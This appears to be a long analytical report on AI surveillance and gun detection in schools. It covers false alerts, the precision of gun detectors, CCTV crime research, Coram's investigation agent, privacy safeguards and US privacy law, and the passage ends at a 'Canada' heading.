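The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) attributes the incident to technological and human errors. The defendants include Omnilert, the school board, the county and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a court order barring the schools from using Omnilert or any comparable detector until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has tested their allegations, but their account of the alert, the cancellation and the principal's call matches the district's timeline.

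The students also say more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. They cite the inspector general, whose finding was slightly different as The Banner reported it. An alert for a resource officer's pistol is correct, but nobody needs to call the police about it. The detector's precision could therefore be somewhat above 1 percent, though it would take a great many such alerts to bring it near half.

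Omnilert told the Baltimore Banner in response to the lawsuit that it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced."

*Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee's page about the lawsuit, recommends that schools log cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. Officers who know that a computer identified the "gun" might approach four teenagers differently.

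### False alarms that people approved

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High School, in the same county, on a Friday evening because of an Omnilert alert. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Under the district's procedure, police come only after safety staff have validated an alert, so either staff validated this one or somebody bypassed them again.

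ZeroEyes, which has its own staff review every detection, has had similar trouble. Its system mistook a clarinet for a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown. In a message to parents, the principal asked them to talk to their child about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the student was holding the instrument like a rifle. According to TechSpot, the district pays $250,000 for the service and wouldn't say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

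In Clute, Texas, ZeroEyes software flagged a shadowy blob as a gun, an employee of the company wrongly confirmed the alert, and children hid in a locked-down school. KCUR's *Kansas wants to use AI to spot guns in schools* (2025) quotes a parent whose daughter was one of the frightened children. JT Wilkins, ZeroEyes' head of sales, told KCUR that false alarms happen but that the company would rather err on the side of caution.

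These cases prove that human review can fail, but not that it is useless, because the public normally hears only about the false alarms that reviewers let through. When a reviewer rejects an image of a clarinet, the school doesn't lock down and reporters don't call. To learn how often review fails, one would need the company's count of everything its staff rejected.

### A gun the cameras didn't see

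On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired 10 shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert gun detection software sent no alert for his pistol.

Omnilert's Mitchell told Undark that there were cameras at the location but that the student had not brandished the weapon in view of cameras "running visual gun detection". He said the company has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera where feasible, which implies that schools sometimes leave it off, perhaps to save money. Coram's customers license gun detection camera by camera, so they could also leave some cameras without it.

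More coverage would help only if the gun was in someone's hand in front of a camera. At Antioch, even a perfect detector might have had very little time. If the pistol had become visible at the first shot and an alert had gone out five seconds later, 12 seconds of shooting would have remained. That might have been enough time for a teacher down the hall to lock a door, but not for the police to arrive.

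Other attacks leave more time. Wilkins argues that ZeroEyes would have helped in the 2019 attack at a Walmart in El Paso, where the gunman stood in the car park with his weapon out for minutes, and in the 2018 attack at a school in Parkland, Florida, where a stairwell camera recorded the gun. These examples are reasonable, but Wilkins sells the product and chose them with hindsight. KCUR cites as a counterexample the 2017 gunman in Las Vegas, who carried his weapons into a hotel in a suitcase.

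### More than a thousand guns

ZeroEyes makes the largest claim of success. It has passed 1,000 "verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" since 2023, according to Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), a reprinted company release. The headline describes them as "real world firearm detections", but a company spokesperson told Undark the count was more than 1,000 "fake and real guns".

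The Grand Island school district near Buffalo, New York, has used ZeroEyes for three years. KCUR reports that the system found toy guns, which ZeroEyes staff identified as fake, and real guns carried by school resource officers. The superintendent, Brian Graham, is very impressed. One of the officers' guns was black against a black jacket, so detecting it was a technical achievement. But none of these detections stopped a gunman, and ZeroEyes' total detections could include many like them.

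ZeroEyes' thousand detections in about three years work out to roughly one a day across what the company describes as thousands of locations. If there were 2,000 locations, each would average one detection about every six years. ZeroEyes told KCUR that its rate of false alerts isn't a number "that we put out there", so nobody outside the company can compare the 1,000 detections with the number of false alerts. Its reported customer retention of 98 percent is better evidence than the detection total that schools are satisfied, although a school that has had neither a gunman nor a false alarm may renew simply because nothing has gone wrong.

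SecurityInfoWatch also reports that Nashville's schools installed "a similar system" after the Antioch shooting, and that it had detected at least six guns by March 2026. That system uses walk-through scanners, so it isn't very similar. Evolv, which makes the scanners, settled a federal case over its advertising in 2024. According to NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High School installs new weapons detection system after deadly shooting* (2025), the scanners use sensors and AI to check people as they walk in, and anyone they flag goes through a second screening. Hoodline's *Weapon Scanner Nabs Nashville Dad With Gun at Glencliff School* (2026) describes one case, in which a scanner detected a pistol on a father who had come to an elementary school to fill in paperwork for his children.

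Those six guns are evidence for checking people at the door. A camera would probably have missed any that stayed in a pocket or a bag. The finds provide almost no evidence about the detectors that Coram, Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell.

### Why most alerts are false

Guns are much rarer in schools than fights, so nearly all of even a very accurate gun detector's alerts can be false. Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras, about as many as Baltimore County says it uses, and each produces one false alert a year. That is a low rate for a camera filming hundreds of people carrying phones, umbrellas and instruments every day. If someone holds a real gun in view of a camera 10 times a year and the software catches 90 percent of them, the district would get 9 correct alerts and 7,000 false ones that year.

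false flags: 7,000 cameras × 1 a year = 7,000

true flags: 10 guns × 0.90 = 9

precision: 9 ÷ 7,009 = 0.13 percent

We can now suppose that a second check, by people or software, removes 99 percent of the false flags and keeps 95 percent of the true ones.

| | False | True | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 7,000 | 9 | 0.13% |
| After the second check | 70 | 8 or 9 | 11% |

The check cuts the district's flags from 19 a day to about three every two weeks. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags are still false, and the detector and the check together miss one or two of the 10 guns.

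These figures are invented, but the first row is not far from what happened in Baltimore County. If "thousands" of alerts means 4,000 in two years, the 7,000 cameras averaged about 0.3 alerts each per year. The detector may have flagged many more, since Omnilert's staff also review images.

Improving the detector's recall barely changes its precision. If it caught all 10 guns, about 88 percent of the alerts in the second row would still be false. Cutting false alerts by 90 percent would help far more, leaving 7 false alerts and 8 or 9 true ones. A buyer should therefore ask Coram, which says its rebuilt detector raises fewer false alarms, how many fewer it raises per camera per year.

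Failures like the one at Kenwood become more frequent as false alerts increase. If staff correctly cancelled all 70 of the district's false alerts each year, but one cancellation in 100 failed to reach somebody who then called the police, armed police would respond to a false alert about every 17 months. With the same staff and procedures, a district that received 1,000 false alerts a year would have about 10 such responses a year.

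### What Kansas asked for

Kansas set aside $10 million for gun detection in schools. According to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools*, the state's request for proposals required the software to detect at least 90 percent of visible, unholstered guns, with no more than 5 percent false positives. It allowed 60 seconds to validate a detection and another 60 seconds to deliver the alert. ZeroEyes was one of three bidders.

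Setting a target in advance is a good idea, and most districts don't seem to have done it. But "5 percent false positives" can mean two very different things.

It may mean that at most 5 percent of alerts are wrong. In the district above, with 9 true alerts a year, that would allow less than one false alert a year from all 7,000 cameras. No public evidence suggests that any vendor comes close to this. It may also mean that the software wrongly flags at most 5 percent of the harmless objects it examines. If 1,000 people carrying such objects walk past a camera each day, that would allow 50 false flags a day from that camera alone, which no school would tolerate.

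The 90 percent target is clearer, but harder to check than it might seem. Real guns appear too rarely to test the system, so somebody has to walk past the cameras with a replica. Ten walks aren't enough, because a detector that catches only 75 percent of guns would still catch at least nine out of ten about a quarter of the time. A hundred walks, in different corridors and at different times of day, would quite reliably distinguish that detector from one that catches 90 percent.

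### A month in Montgomery County

Montgomery County, also in Maryland, tried VOLT AI at three high schools for a month from 2 March 2026. The software used existing cameras to flag possible dangers, and trained school staff reviewed every flag and decided how to respond, according to Montgomery County Public Schools' *Three High Schools to Pilot AI-Supported Safety Tool* (2026). The district wrote to families about the trial on 8 February. The next day a 16-year-old shot a classmate at Wootton High School, which was not in the trial.

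VOLT AI's founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, told The Banner he didn't believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his product, because a person examines each flagged event before it goes to a school or a 911 centre. But Omnilert also had people look at the Kenwood image. VOLT's reviewers may do better, since the company says they investigate each event from different perspectives. Having them judge the Kenwood footage without knowing what it was could test this.

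The trial could have measured false alarms quite well, but it would almost certainly have revealed nothing about missed guns unless the district staged tests with replicas. If a district of 165 schools has 10 visible guns a year, the chance that one appears at any of three given schools in a given month is about 1.5 percent.

The Banner reported that under the agreement, VOLT AI would also look for "suspicious activity", including loitering and erratic movement. Any count of alerts would have to separate these from weapon alerts, because correct alerts about loitering don't show that the software can recognise a pistol.

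The superintendent signed the agreement on 4 November 2025, and the district released it on 23 July 2026 after a records request and an initial reply that no such documents existed. In FOX 5 DC's *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*, the superintendent said the district was still evaluating various technologies and would disclose its findings when it finished. If those findings include a table of alerts by type, with the number that staff judged correct, the district will have published more than any other in this record.

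### Should a person check before the police come?

By the companies' own figures, having a person check an image before an alert goes out adds almost no delay, though speed is the usual argument for skipping that check. ZeroEyes says its staff can check an image and send an alert as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds after detection. Coram promises an alert in under 5 or under 10 seconds with no person involved.

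Three seconds is a best case, though, and probably too short to judge a difficult picture. Baltimore County's staff took one to two minutes to correctly reject the Kenwood alert, which Omnilert's reviewers had passed. A reviewer in a hurry may agree with the software, particularly if the picture is poor and the consequences of ignoring a real gun are terrible.

Reviewers also get tired, and in the example above they would see one real gun for every 779 flags. Fatigue isn't a problem for a second model, but a blurry hand at an odd angle is likely to fool both models. It can also fool people if they see only the same frame. Either kind of reviewer would benefit most from new information, such as the ten seconds before the alert or a view from another camera. At Kenwood, a phone call to the football coach might have been enough to resolve the alert.

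The acceptable delay depends on what the alert triggers. Locking doors is worth doing within seconds, as the Antioch shooting shows, and a false lockdown frightens children but doesn't put them at gunpoint. Police took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report, and another 30 seconds of checking would have made that about 8 percent longer. The delay would have mattered if there had been a gunman, but that risk was small compared with the risk of sending armed officers to confront four boys with a bag of chips.

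A school could send the software's alert to its own security staff immediately, let them lock the doors, and have one of them check live video before anyone calls 911. A school using Coram can get close to this by leaving Automatic Dispatch off for gun alerts, as long as someone trained to check the alerts is on duty whenever students are on the grounds, including after football practice.

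## What field studies say about cameras, crime and solving cases

Most school investigations involve ordinary incidents, such as fights, thefts or falls, rather than guns. Coram built its agent for these cases, and the value of searching footage faster depends on how often the footage shows what happened. Criminologists have studied this for decades, usually in research on closed-circuit television (CCTV). None of their studies covers Coram, and most predate AI search.

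### Preventing crime

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, pooled 76 evaluations from 40 years of research. Each compared the change in crime in an area that got cameras with the change over the same period in an area without them. The average "relative effect" was 1.14. If both areas started with 100 crimes a year and the area without cameras stayed at 100, the area with cameras would fall to about 88 (100 ÷ 1.14). SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) gives the average reduction as 13 percent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, used a different conversion and got 10 percent.

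The average hides large differences. In this table, a range that includes 1 is compatible with cameras having no effect.

| Evaluations | Relative effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 1.07–1.22 |
| Car parks | 1.59 | 1.05–2.39 |
| Vehicle crime | 1.16 | 1.02–1.34 |
| Violent crime | 1.05 | 0.95–1.16 |
| Cameras that someone watches live | 1.17 | 1.08–1.27 |
| Cameras that only record | 1.02 | 0.95–1.08 |

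Crime also fell in residential areas, but the average effects in city centres and on public transport were not statistically significant. Crime mostly didn't move elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that, of the 50 studies that checked for displacement, 6 found it and 15 found that nearby areas benefited too.

The last two rows matter most for Coram because most schools use cameras that only record. Adding an agent that searches the recordings doesn't mean someone is watching the cameras live. The agent might still deter theft if people learned that the school now catches thieves, but these studies can't show that.

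Coram's live alerts are closer to active watching than to recording alone, but the benefit of watching may be smaller than the table suggests. Gaffney and colleagues note that the review included no British evaluations of cameras that only record, and British schemes had larger effects than average. The comparison between watched and recording-only cameras is therefore partly a comparison between Britain and other countries. Watching also helps only if somebody can respond. In an older study of 13 English schemes, control-room staff often had no direct line to the police, so when they saw a crime they could only dial 999.

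Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* reviewed seven stricter studies, all randomised or natural experiments in which chance or an outside event decided where the cameras went. Crime fell by 24 to 28 percent on public streets and in urban subway stations, but not in parking facilities, where the larger review found its biggest effect. Seven studies are too few to settle which review is right, but the disagreement suggests that a buyer shouldn't apply either average to a particular building.

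### Cameras in schools

In a 2021 national study, Ben Fisher, Higgins and a colleague followed American schools over time and compared those that added cameras with those that didn't. They found no effect on any of the crime or punishment outcomes they measured. Tracking schools over time gives better evidence than comparing them at a single moment, since schools with more trouble may buy more cameras.

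Cameras may also affect how students feel at school. Safety+Health's *Students feel less safe in schools with indoor security cameras* describes a survey of nearly 55,000 students in 98 Maryland middle and high schools, where trained observers recorded the security measures. Students in schools with more indoor cameras felt less safe, less supported and less fairly treated. Students in schools with moderate use of outdoor cameras felt more supported. One of the researchers told ASU News, in *New ASU research finds that some security measures make students feel less* (2018), that students probably see indoor cameras as a way to get them in trouble. But it's also possible that unsafe schools install more indoor cameras.

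Neither study tested whether cameras help a school find out what happened, which is what Coram's agent is for. A school could have as many fights as before and still handle each one more fairly because staff saw on video who started it.

### What investigators got from 251,195 railway crimes

Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, measured how often video helped investigations of crimes on the British railways. British Transport Police supervisors must record at the end of each investigation whether video was useful and, if not, why. For crimes from 2011 to 2015, investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent of all cases.

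The last column below is an estimate of what better search software could have changed.

| What happened | Share of crimes | What better search could do |
|---|---|---|
| The footage was useful | 29.4% | Save time |
| Officers didn't request the recording | 20.1% | Perhaps find something |
| Officers watched it but didn't see the incident | 10.5% | Help if they missed it or another camera caught it |
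| The system recorded over it first | 2.9% | Help if someone searches sooner |
| Officers got the wrong recording | 0.5% | Probably help |
| No camera covered the place | 29.2% | Nothing |
| The images were too poor | 4.9% | Very little |
| The camera system was faulty | 2.4% | Nothing |

Software could do little or nothing in about 37 percent of cases, even on a network with unusually many cameras. An agent can sometimes work around a blind spot by finding the thief on the way out. In the tablet example, the only nearby camera is in the corridor, so the agent might find footage of the thief leaving, but it can't show what happened inside the storeroom.

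Unrequested footage is the most promising category. The footage officers did obtain was useful 65 percent of the time. If unrequested footage had been useful as often, the share of crimes with useful video would have risen from 29 to 42 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because officers who already have overwhelming evidence sometimes don't ask for video, and some of the unrequested recordings may never have existed.

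Long searches seem to be part of the problem. Half of the crimes were known to have happened within a window of six minutes or less, while the tablets could have disappeared at any point in 67 hours. In Ashby's statistical model, footage becomes less available and less useful as the window grows. Applied to the overall averages, the model implies that going from six minutes to 67 hours would cut the share of cases with useful footage from 29 percent to roughly 16 percent. Ashby suggests that officers may not collect video that would take too long to watch, which would no longer be a reason if software could search a weekend of footage in minutes.

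Schools differ from railways in ways that could help Coram. A school already holds its own recordings, whereas 25 train companies ran separate camera networks. School staff may also recognise a student from a picture too blurry for a detective to use. But schools don't usually put cameras in classrooms, and much of what warehouse managers want to know, such as why a conveyor stopped, doesn't involve crime.

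Suppose a school has 100 incidents a year, its footage follows the railway pattern, and staff spend two hours reviewing video for each of 45 incidents. If the agent cuts that to ten minutes each, including the time to check its answer, the school saves about 82 hours a year. Searching footage for the 20 incidents that staff used to skip would take just over three hours and might produce useful footage for as many as 13 of them. Some schools would value that footage more than the saved time, but a figure for "hours saved" would not include it.

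### Would police have solved the case anyway?

Police solved 56 percent of the railway robberies with useful footage and 9 percent of those without it. Video may not account for the whole difference, because supervisors judged the footage after the investigation and would naturally call it useful if it had led to a suspect. Ashby also warns that the study can't establish cause.

An Australian study gives a more cautious estimate. *Does CCTV help police solve crime?* matched offences on the New South Wales rail network where police had requested footage with similar offences where they hadn't. Police solved 24.8 percent of the cases with a request and 21.0 percent of those without. The overall difference was 3.8 percentage points, but it was larger for theft and property damage than for assault. The comparison includes requests that turned up nothing useful, so it comes closer to measuring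 the average benefit of requesting footage.

Wheeler describes a similar result from Dallas in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*. Police there installed 329 public cameras between 2014 and 2017. Wheeler and a co-author looked at more than 15,000 thefts near the cameras and estimated that the cameras had helped clear fewer than 300, or less than one extra cleared theft per camera. (Clearing a case almost always meant an arrest.) Wheeler doubts the cameras were worth their cost for this benefit alone. Coram's customers can make a better case for the expense because they already own the cameras and pay only for the software.

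*The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance (2025)* found that neither cameras nor gunshot sensors helped Chicago police clear shootings. Police cleared more nonfatal shootings where they had support centres, where staff combine information from several technologies. Coram also combines video with other records, but the centres relied on trained people to do this, and the study included the centres only as a control variable.

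### AI outside the laboratory

Milwaukee installed new cameras and video analytics at busy, high-crime intersections. CrimeSolutions' *Milwaukee's (Wis.) Closed-Circuit Television Camera Program* reports a clearance rate 14 percent higher than at matched intersections without cameras. The comparison can't separate the effect of the analytics from that of the cameras, so it provides little evidence of what software would add for a school that already has 60 cameras.

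In a test on real police recordings, AI models couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun, in a quarter of cases, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). Body cameras shake and sit close to the action, so the error rate could be quite different for a fixed corridor camera.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, spent three months testing Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, the body-camera company Axon, says it halves the time officers spend writing reports, a claim much like Coram's. The department decided not to keep the software because it didn't save time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Searching video is a different task, but both products give a person a draft to check, and checking can use up the time the software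 saves.

### A trial of "hours to minutes"

Coram could test its own claim in a similar way, with better controls than any of the camera studies above. In a district with 20 schools that already uses Coram, a computer could randomly assign each investigation request either to Deep Investigation or to a staff member using Coram's ordinary search and door logs. Both groups would then have the same buildings, cameras and staff. Comparing the agent with a person searching old video by hand would credit it with savings that ordinary search already provides. A district that isn't yet a customer would want a third group using its current system.

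Researchers should time each investigation from when someone asks the question until a person has checked the clips and settled on an answer. They should record staff time separately from waiting time, since a deputy head can do other work while the agent searches. They should also count investigations that end without an answer, or the software could look fast just because it stops searching early.

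Speed is easy to measure, even though investigation times vary a lot. If about two thirds of them fall between a third of the typical time and three times it, a test would need about 40 investigations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the time. If the agent is ten times faster, about six in each group should be enough.

Accuracy is harder to measure because nobody knows everything that happened in a month of real footage. The district could stage events, such as a volunteer carrying a marked box out of a storeroom, without telling the people who investigate them. It should also include questions about events that never happened, to see whether the agent invents a culprit. The district would need about 200 staged events in each group, or 20 for each school in the district, to distinguish a method that finds 90 percent of them from one that finds 80 percent.

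## Privacy, security breaches and the law

American organisations delete most of their security footage unwatched, which has protected people's privacy. A school's cameras may record the same boy eating alone every day in March, but nobody will spend hours finding that out. Someone with software that can search months of video can find it out by asking one question.

Governments already use similar tools. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) quotes a Financial Times article in which a European official, whose country uses one to monitor its cities, says, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects." Users can search for two men handing a bag to each other, or for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day.

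Price is no longer much of an obstacle to analysing surveillance video. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) estimated that Google's Gemini could analyse streamed video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, analysing the 72,000 hours that 100 school cameras record in a month would cost $7,200. Paying people $20 an hour to watch the same video would cost $1.44 million.

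Coram's sample questions vary widely in how much they intrude on people. For example, the agent can work out how long students took to complete a fire drill without identifying anyone. Checking whether any employees worked unsafely on ladders today will often lead to a conversation with a particular employee. Tracing how "this person" moved across a store before a theft is reasonable if that person is the thief. Another question is about customers who sampled a product and left without buying, none of whom did anything wrong.

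The same search box will accept questions that Coram would not advertise. A manager could ask which workers spend their breaks with the union organiser, and a church could ask which families use its food pantry most often. Stanley worries about instructions such as "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood." A buyer could type a few requests like these during a trial to see whether the software refuses them.

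Coram's investors argue that AI can improve privacy. Ryu and colleagues wrote that agents "can be trained to identify only threats and problematic behavior". This is a fair description of a gun detector, but Coram sells Deep Investigation as a tool that customers can ask almost anything. The tool does have one privacy benefit, which is that a deputy head who opens three clips of a fight sees far fewer bystanders than one who plays back footage of the whole lunchtime.

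### Trust and second uses

Critics of school surveillance worry most about what happens to information after a school collects it for a good reason. In *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Ray and Boitey describe a Florida district that gave police its students' grades and attendance records. The police used the records to list "potential future criminals", including students who had done nothing wrong. The school board ended the arrangement after 30 organisations campaigned against it.

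Security video can be shared in the same way. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026), also from Brookings, cites an investigation which found that police had used school districts' footage to help immigration enforcement, sometimes without the districts' knowledge. Some user agreements from Flock Safety, a camera company, reportedly let the company share footage on request, without a warrant. Flock says its customers control access, and in 2026 it added a way for agencies to turn off all federal sharing. None of this involved Coram, which says it has never received a government request for information. But police can ask a school for footage instead, so Coram's statement gives parents little information about this risk.

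Ray and Boitey also argue that surveillance can make schools less safe. Students have told researchers that it makes them less willing to confide in adults, including about a classmate in crisis. A warning from a student is one of a school's best chances to prevent an attack. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how many warnings a school loses by adding cameras or AI. Video that clears a wrongly blamed student might increase trust.

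The students under the most surveillance also have good reasons to want protection. In a survey cited by Ray and Boitey, 37 percent of Black and 40 percent of Hispanic secondary students agreed they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53 percent of white students. A 2025 study they cite found surveillance technology more often in large urban high schools with more minority and low-income students. Both the software's benefits and its mistakes would therefore affect those students most.

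Older surveys measured feelings about being watched more directly. In October 2022, about a third of roughly 500 students aged 14 to 18 told the ACLU they always felt watched. Two months later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI at work. Sixty-one percent opposed using it to track workers' movements while they worked, and 81 percent thought monitoring with AI would definitely or probably make workers feel inappropriately watched. Pew surveyed the general public, though, and people who work in a warehouse with such cameras may feel differently.

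In 2022 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found that 44 percent of teachers knew of at least one student at their school whom police had contacted because of surveillance programs. *Does Facial Recognition Belong in Schools?* (Tamez-Robledo, 2024) misreports this as police having contacted more than 40 percent of students, a widely repeated figure that is far too high. The poll question was also about computer-monitoring software, not cameras.

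Parents have few chances to object. Ray and Boitey report that only 10 percent of parents attended a school board meeting in the past year, so a board vote is weak evidence that families agree. Baltimore County asked its community whether to keep its gun detector only after the system had flagged a student's bag of chips and police had handcuffed the student.

### What Coram's safeguards cover

According to *AI Surveillance Privacy Concerns in 2026* (Waters, 2026), Coram's customers must turn on AI features themselves, facial recognition stays off unless someone configures it, and customers decide how long to keep video. These are sensible defaults, but they leave nearly every decision to the customer and give the people on camera no say.

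Once an organisation's administrator turns on Coram's facial recognition, it runs on every camera the organisation has, according to Jain's undated help article, *Person of interest and face recognition*. When Jain wrote it, customers couldn't exclude particular cameras, though Coram planned to add the option. A school that wanted to recognise banned visitors at the front door would therefore also have been scanning faces outside the nurse's office. Verkada lets customers enable facial recognition on individual cameras, and a buyer should check whether Coram now does too.

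Once the feature is on, staff can browse thumbnails of every face the cameras have captured, according to Coram's *Managing Faces, Profiles, and Persons of Interest*. They can click on a face to see that person's clips, give the face a name, and set an alert for the next time it appears. The list can therefore include students who aren't under suspicion.

Waters says Coram limits facial recognition to specific investigations and prevents continuous identity tracking by default. That is hard to reconcile with Coram's product page, *Facial Recognition Security System*, which advertises "continuous surveillance" and 24/7 monitoring and recommends the feature for schools. Waters's description stops being accurate once an administrator turns the feature on.

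The product page also contradicts itself about where the data goes. It says possible matches go to the cloud for a second check, but an answer further down says all processing happens on site and the data doesn't cross the internet. The difference matters because if face data is stolen, people can't change their faces as they would a password.

Even with facial recognition off, Coram's software can search for a red coat and help a user follow whoever is wearing it from camera to camera. In a school of 400, a teacher watching the clip will probably know who the student is, so Waters's promise of search "without exposing personal identities" makes more sense for a railway station than for a school.

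The rule about turning on AI features may also have a gap, because Waters described it in January 2026, before Deep Investigation launched in May as part of every video subscription. A school should ask whether the agent stays off until someone enables it, and whether the school can limit which employees use it and which cameras it searches.

Letting customers decide how long to keep video protects privacy, since nobody can search footage that has been deleted. But an agent that can search months of footage gives customers a reason to keep it that long, and clips that staff archive outlast the recordings they came from. Blurring protects people in the clips a school shares, but staff with access can presumably still open the originals.

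The most useful safeguard for the people on camera would be a log of who asked Deep Investigation what, about whom, and which clips they opened. Waters says buyers now expect to see who accessed data and why. Someone other than the person searching should be able to check the log, for example to find out if a deputy head had searched for the same girl 40 times in a month.

Visitors have a similar but smaller problem. Under Coram's *Privacy Policy* (2026), visitor records stay in the cloud until the host organisation asks Coram to delete them or closes its account, so a parent who attends one meeting could remain on file for years. The records include photographs and can include a visitor's driving licence number and date of birth. Coram says it does not use facial recognition on these photographs. Staff can click a search button beside a visitor's photo, but the search starts from the time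 of check-in, which is consistent with Coram's claim.

### Who owns the video

Coram also passes most of the legal responsibility to its customers. Its terms of service (Coram, 2024) require them to notify everyone on camera, obtain "each individual's consent" to the use of their personal data, and comply with every applicable law. A school would need consent from its students, its staff, and occasional visitors such as couriers. Few customers are likely to have obtained consent from everyone they record. Coram may audit the consents, and a customer that breaches its privacy obligations must cover Coram's resulting losses.

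Coram's terms are confusing about who owns customers' footage. Under them, the customer owns its data, including "images and video recordings", but Coram owns "the Recordings", meaning video and other data that Coram's hardware sends to the company, and may use them for marketing and to improve its products. Yet Waters promises customers "full ownership" of their footage, and Coram says in its November 2026 privacy policy that it handles customers' video only on the customers' instructions.

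These statements can't all be true of the same clip. The clause about recordings may have been written for Coram's own cameras, but Coram defines hardware broadly enough to include the on-site appliance. Coram has already used customers' images for product development, to train its search index. The 2024 terms don't apply to a customer with a separate written agreement, so a school district should negotiate one that forbids marketing use and states whether Coram may train AI on images of its students.

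### The laws a buyer has to follow

The United States has no general privacy law for security cameras. The rules depend on the state, on who owns the building, and on whether the software scans faces.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Private organisations | Written notice and a written release before scanning a face | People whose faces were scanned can sue |
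| Texas biometric law | Organisations with a commercial purpose | Notice and consent, with a security exemption for AI since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| Colorado's biometric rules, from July 2025 | Businesses and employers | A written policy and consent | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| New York's 2023 order | Public and private schools | No facial recognition | State education department |
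| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Schools that take federal education money | Parents' access to student records, limits on sharing them | US Department of Education |

Companies face the greatest legal risk in Illinois, where the biometric privacy law lets each person collect $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A warehouse that scanned the faces of 200 workers and 50 regular drivers without written releases could owe $250,000 for carelessness alone. Before a 2024 amendment, a company could face a separate penalty for every scan, so the total for a camera over a busy door would have been ruinous.

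A warehouse can collect releases from its staff, but a shop can't realistically get one from everyone who walks in. The safest course for a shop in Illinois is to leave facial recognition off. A chain with stores in several states might then have to turn it off in all of them, if Coram's setting still applies to the whole organisation. The Illinois law doesn't bind government agencies, so private schools have to follow it but public schools don't.

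Texas has loosened its biometric rules through an AI law, signed in June 2025, that exempts systems used to prevent or investigate crime and security incidents. In August, Verkada announced in *Facial Recognition-Based Technology Now Available in Texas* (2025) that customers there could turn on face search, which suggests that vendors see less legal risk in the state than before. Colorado's new rules require consent, but employers can make it a condition of the job when the purpose is workplace security, so workers have little choice unless they are willing to resign.

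New York banned facial recognition in schools after a long dispute over a system in the Lockport district, near Buffalo. The ban doesn't cover gun detection or plain-language search, so a school there could still buy most of what Coram sells. After a 2018 shooting killed 10 people at Santa Fe High School, one Texas district used facial recognition for four years. Tamez-Robledo reports that the system sent a few alerts but played no part in any major incident, and that the district dropped it because it cost $1,800 per camera per year.

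Its police chief, Ruben Espinoza, would still recommend it, but thinks schools should keep a captured face only long enough to compare it with photographs of banned people. Under that rule, Coram would have to remove its browsable list of every captured face.

#### When school video becomes a student's record

FERPA covers records that a school maintains and that relate directly to a student. Ordinary corridor footage usually doesn't qualify, but a clip that the school keeps to discipline a student does. If the school's law enforcement unit controls the cameras and records for safety reasons, the video counts as a law enforcement record instead, according to New Hampshire School Safety Resources' *Cameras and Surveillance* (2023). Two schools with identical footage of a fight can therefore have different legal obligations to parents.

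Bricker Graydon's *U.S. Department of Education provides guidance on how FERPA relates to videos* describes a case in which a video showed six students hazing two others. The department treated the video as a record of all of them. Parents could view it, but the school first had to blur or cut out the other students if it could do so without destroying the video's meaning.

Neither example involved an AI agent, but the same reasoning should apply to one. If Deep Investigation writes a report on where a particular boy went on Friday and the school keeps it, the report is probably his education record, even though the raw footage was not any student's education record. His parents could then ask to see the report and challenge it as inaccurate. That right would be valuable if the software had followed the wrong person in a grey hoodie, but the parents could use it only if they knew the report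 existed.

FERPA doesn't limit how much data a school collects, and it lets schools share records without consent in an emergency or under a subpoena. Families can't sue under it. Hurkadli and Stewart add that the government has moved, closed or reassigned parts of the Department of Education, including its Student Privacy Policy Office.

More than 20 states have student-privacy laws similar to California's, which bars education technology companies from selling student data or building profiles for non-educational purposes. These laws mainly target online learning products, so they may not cover a security company. Idaho has clarified that its student-data rules apply to generative AI and requires districts to adopt a policy on it.

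#### Canada

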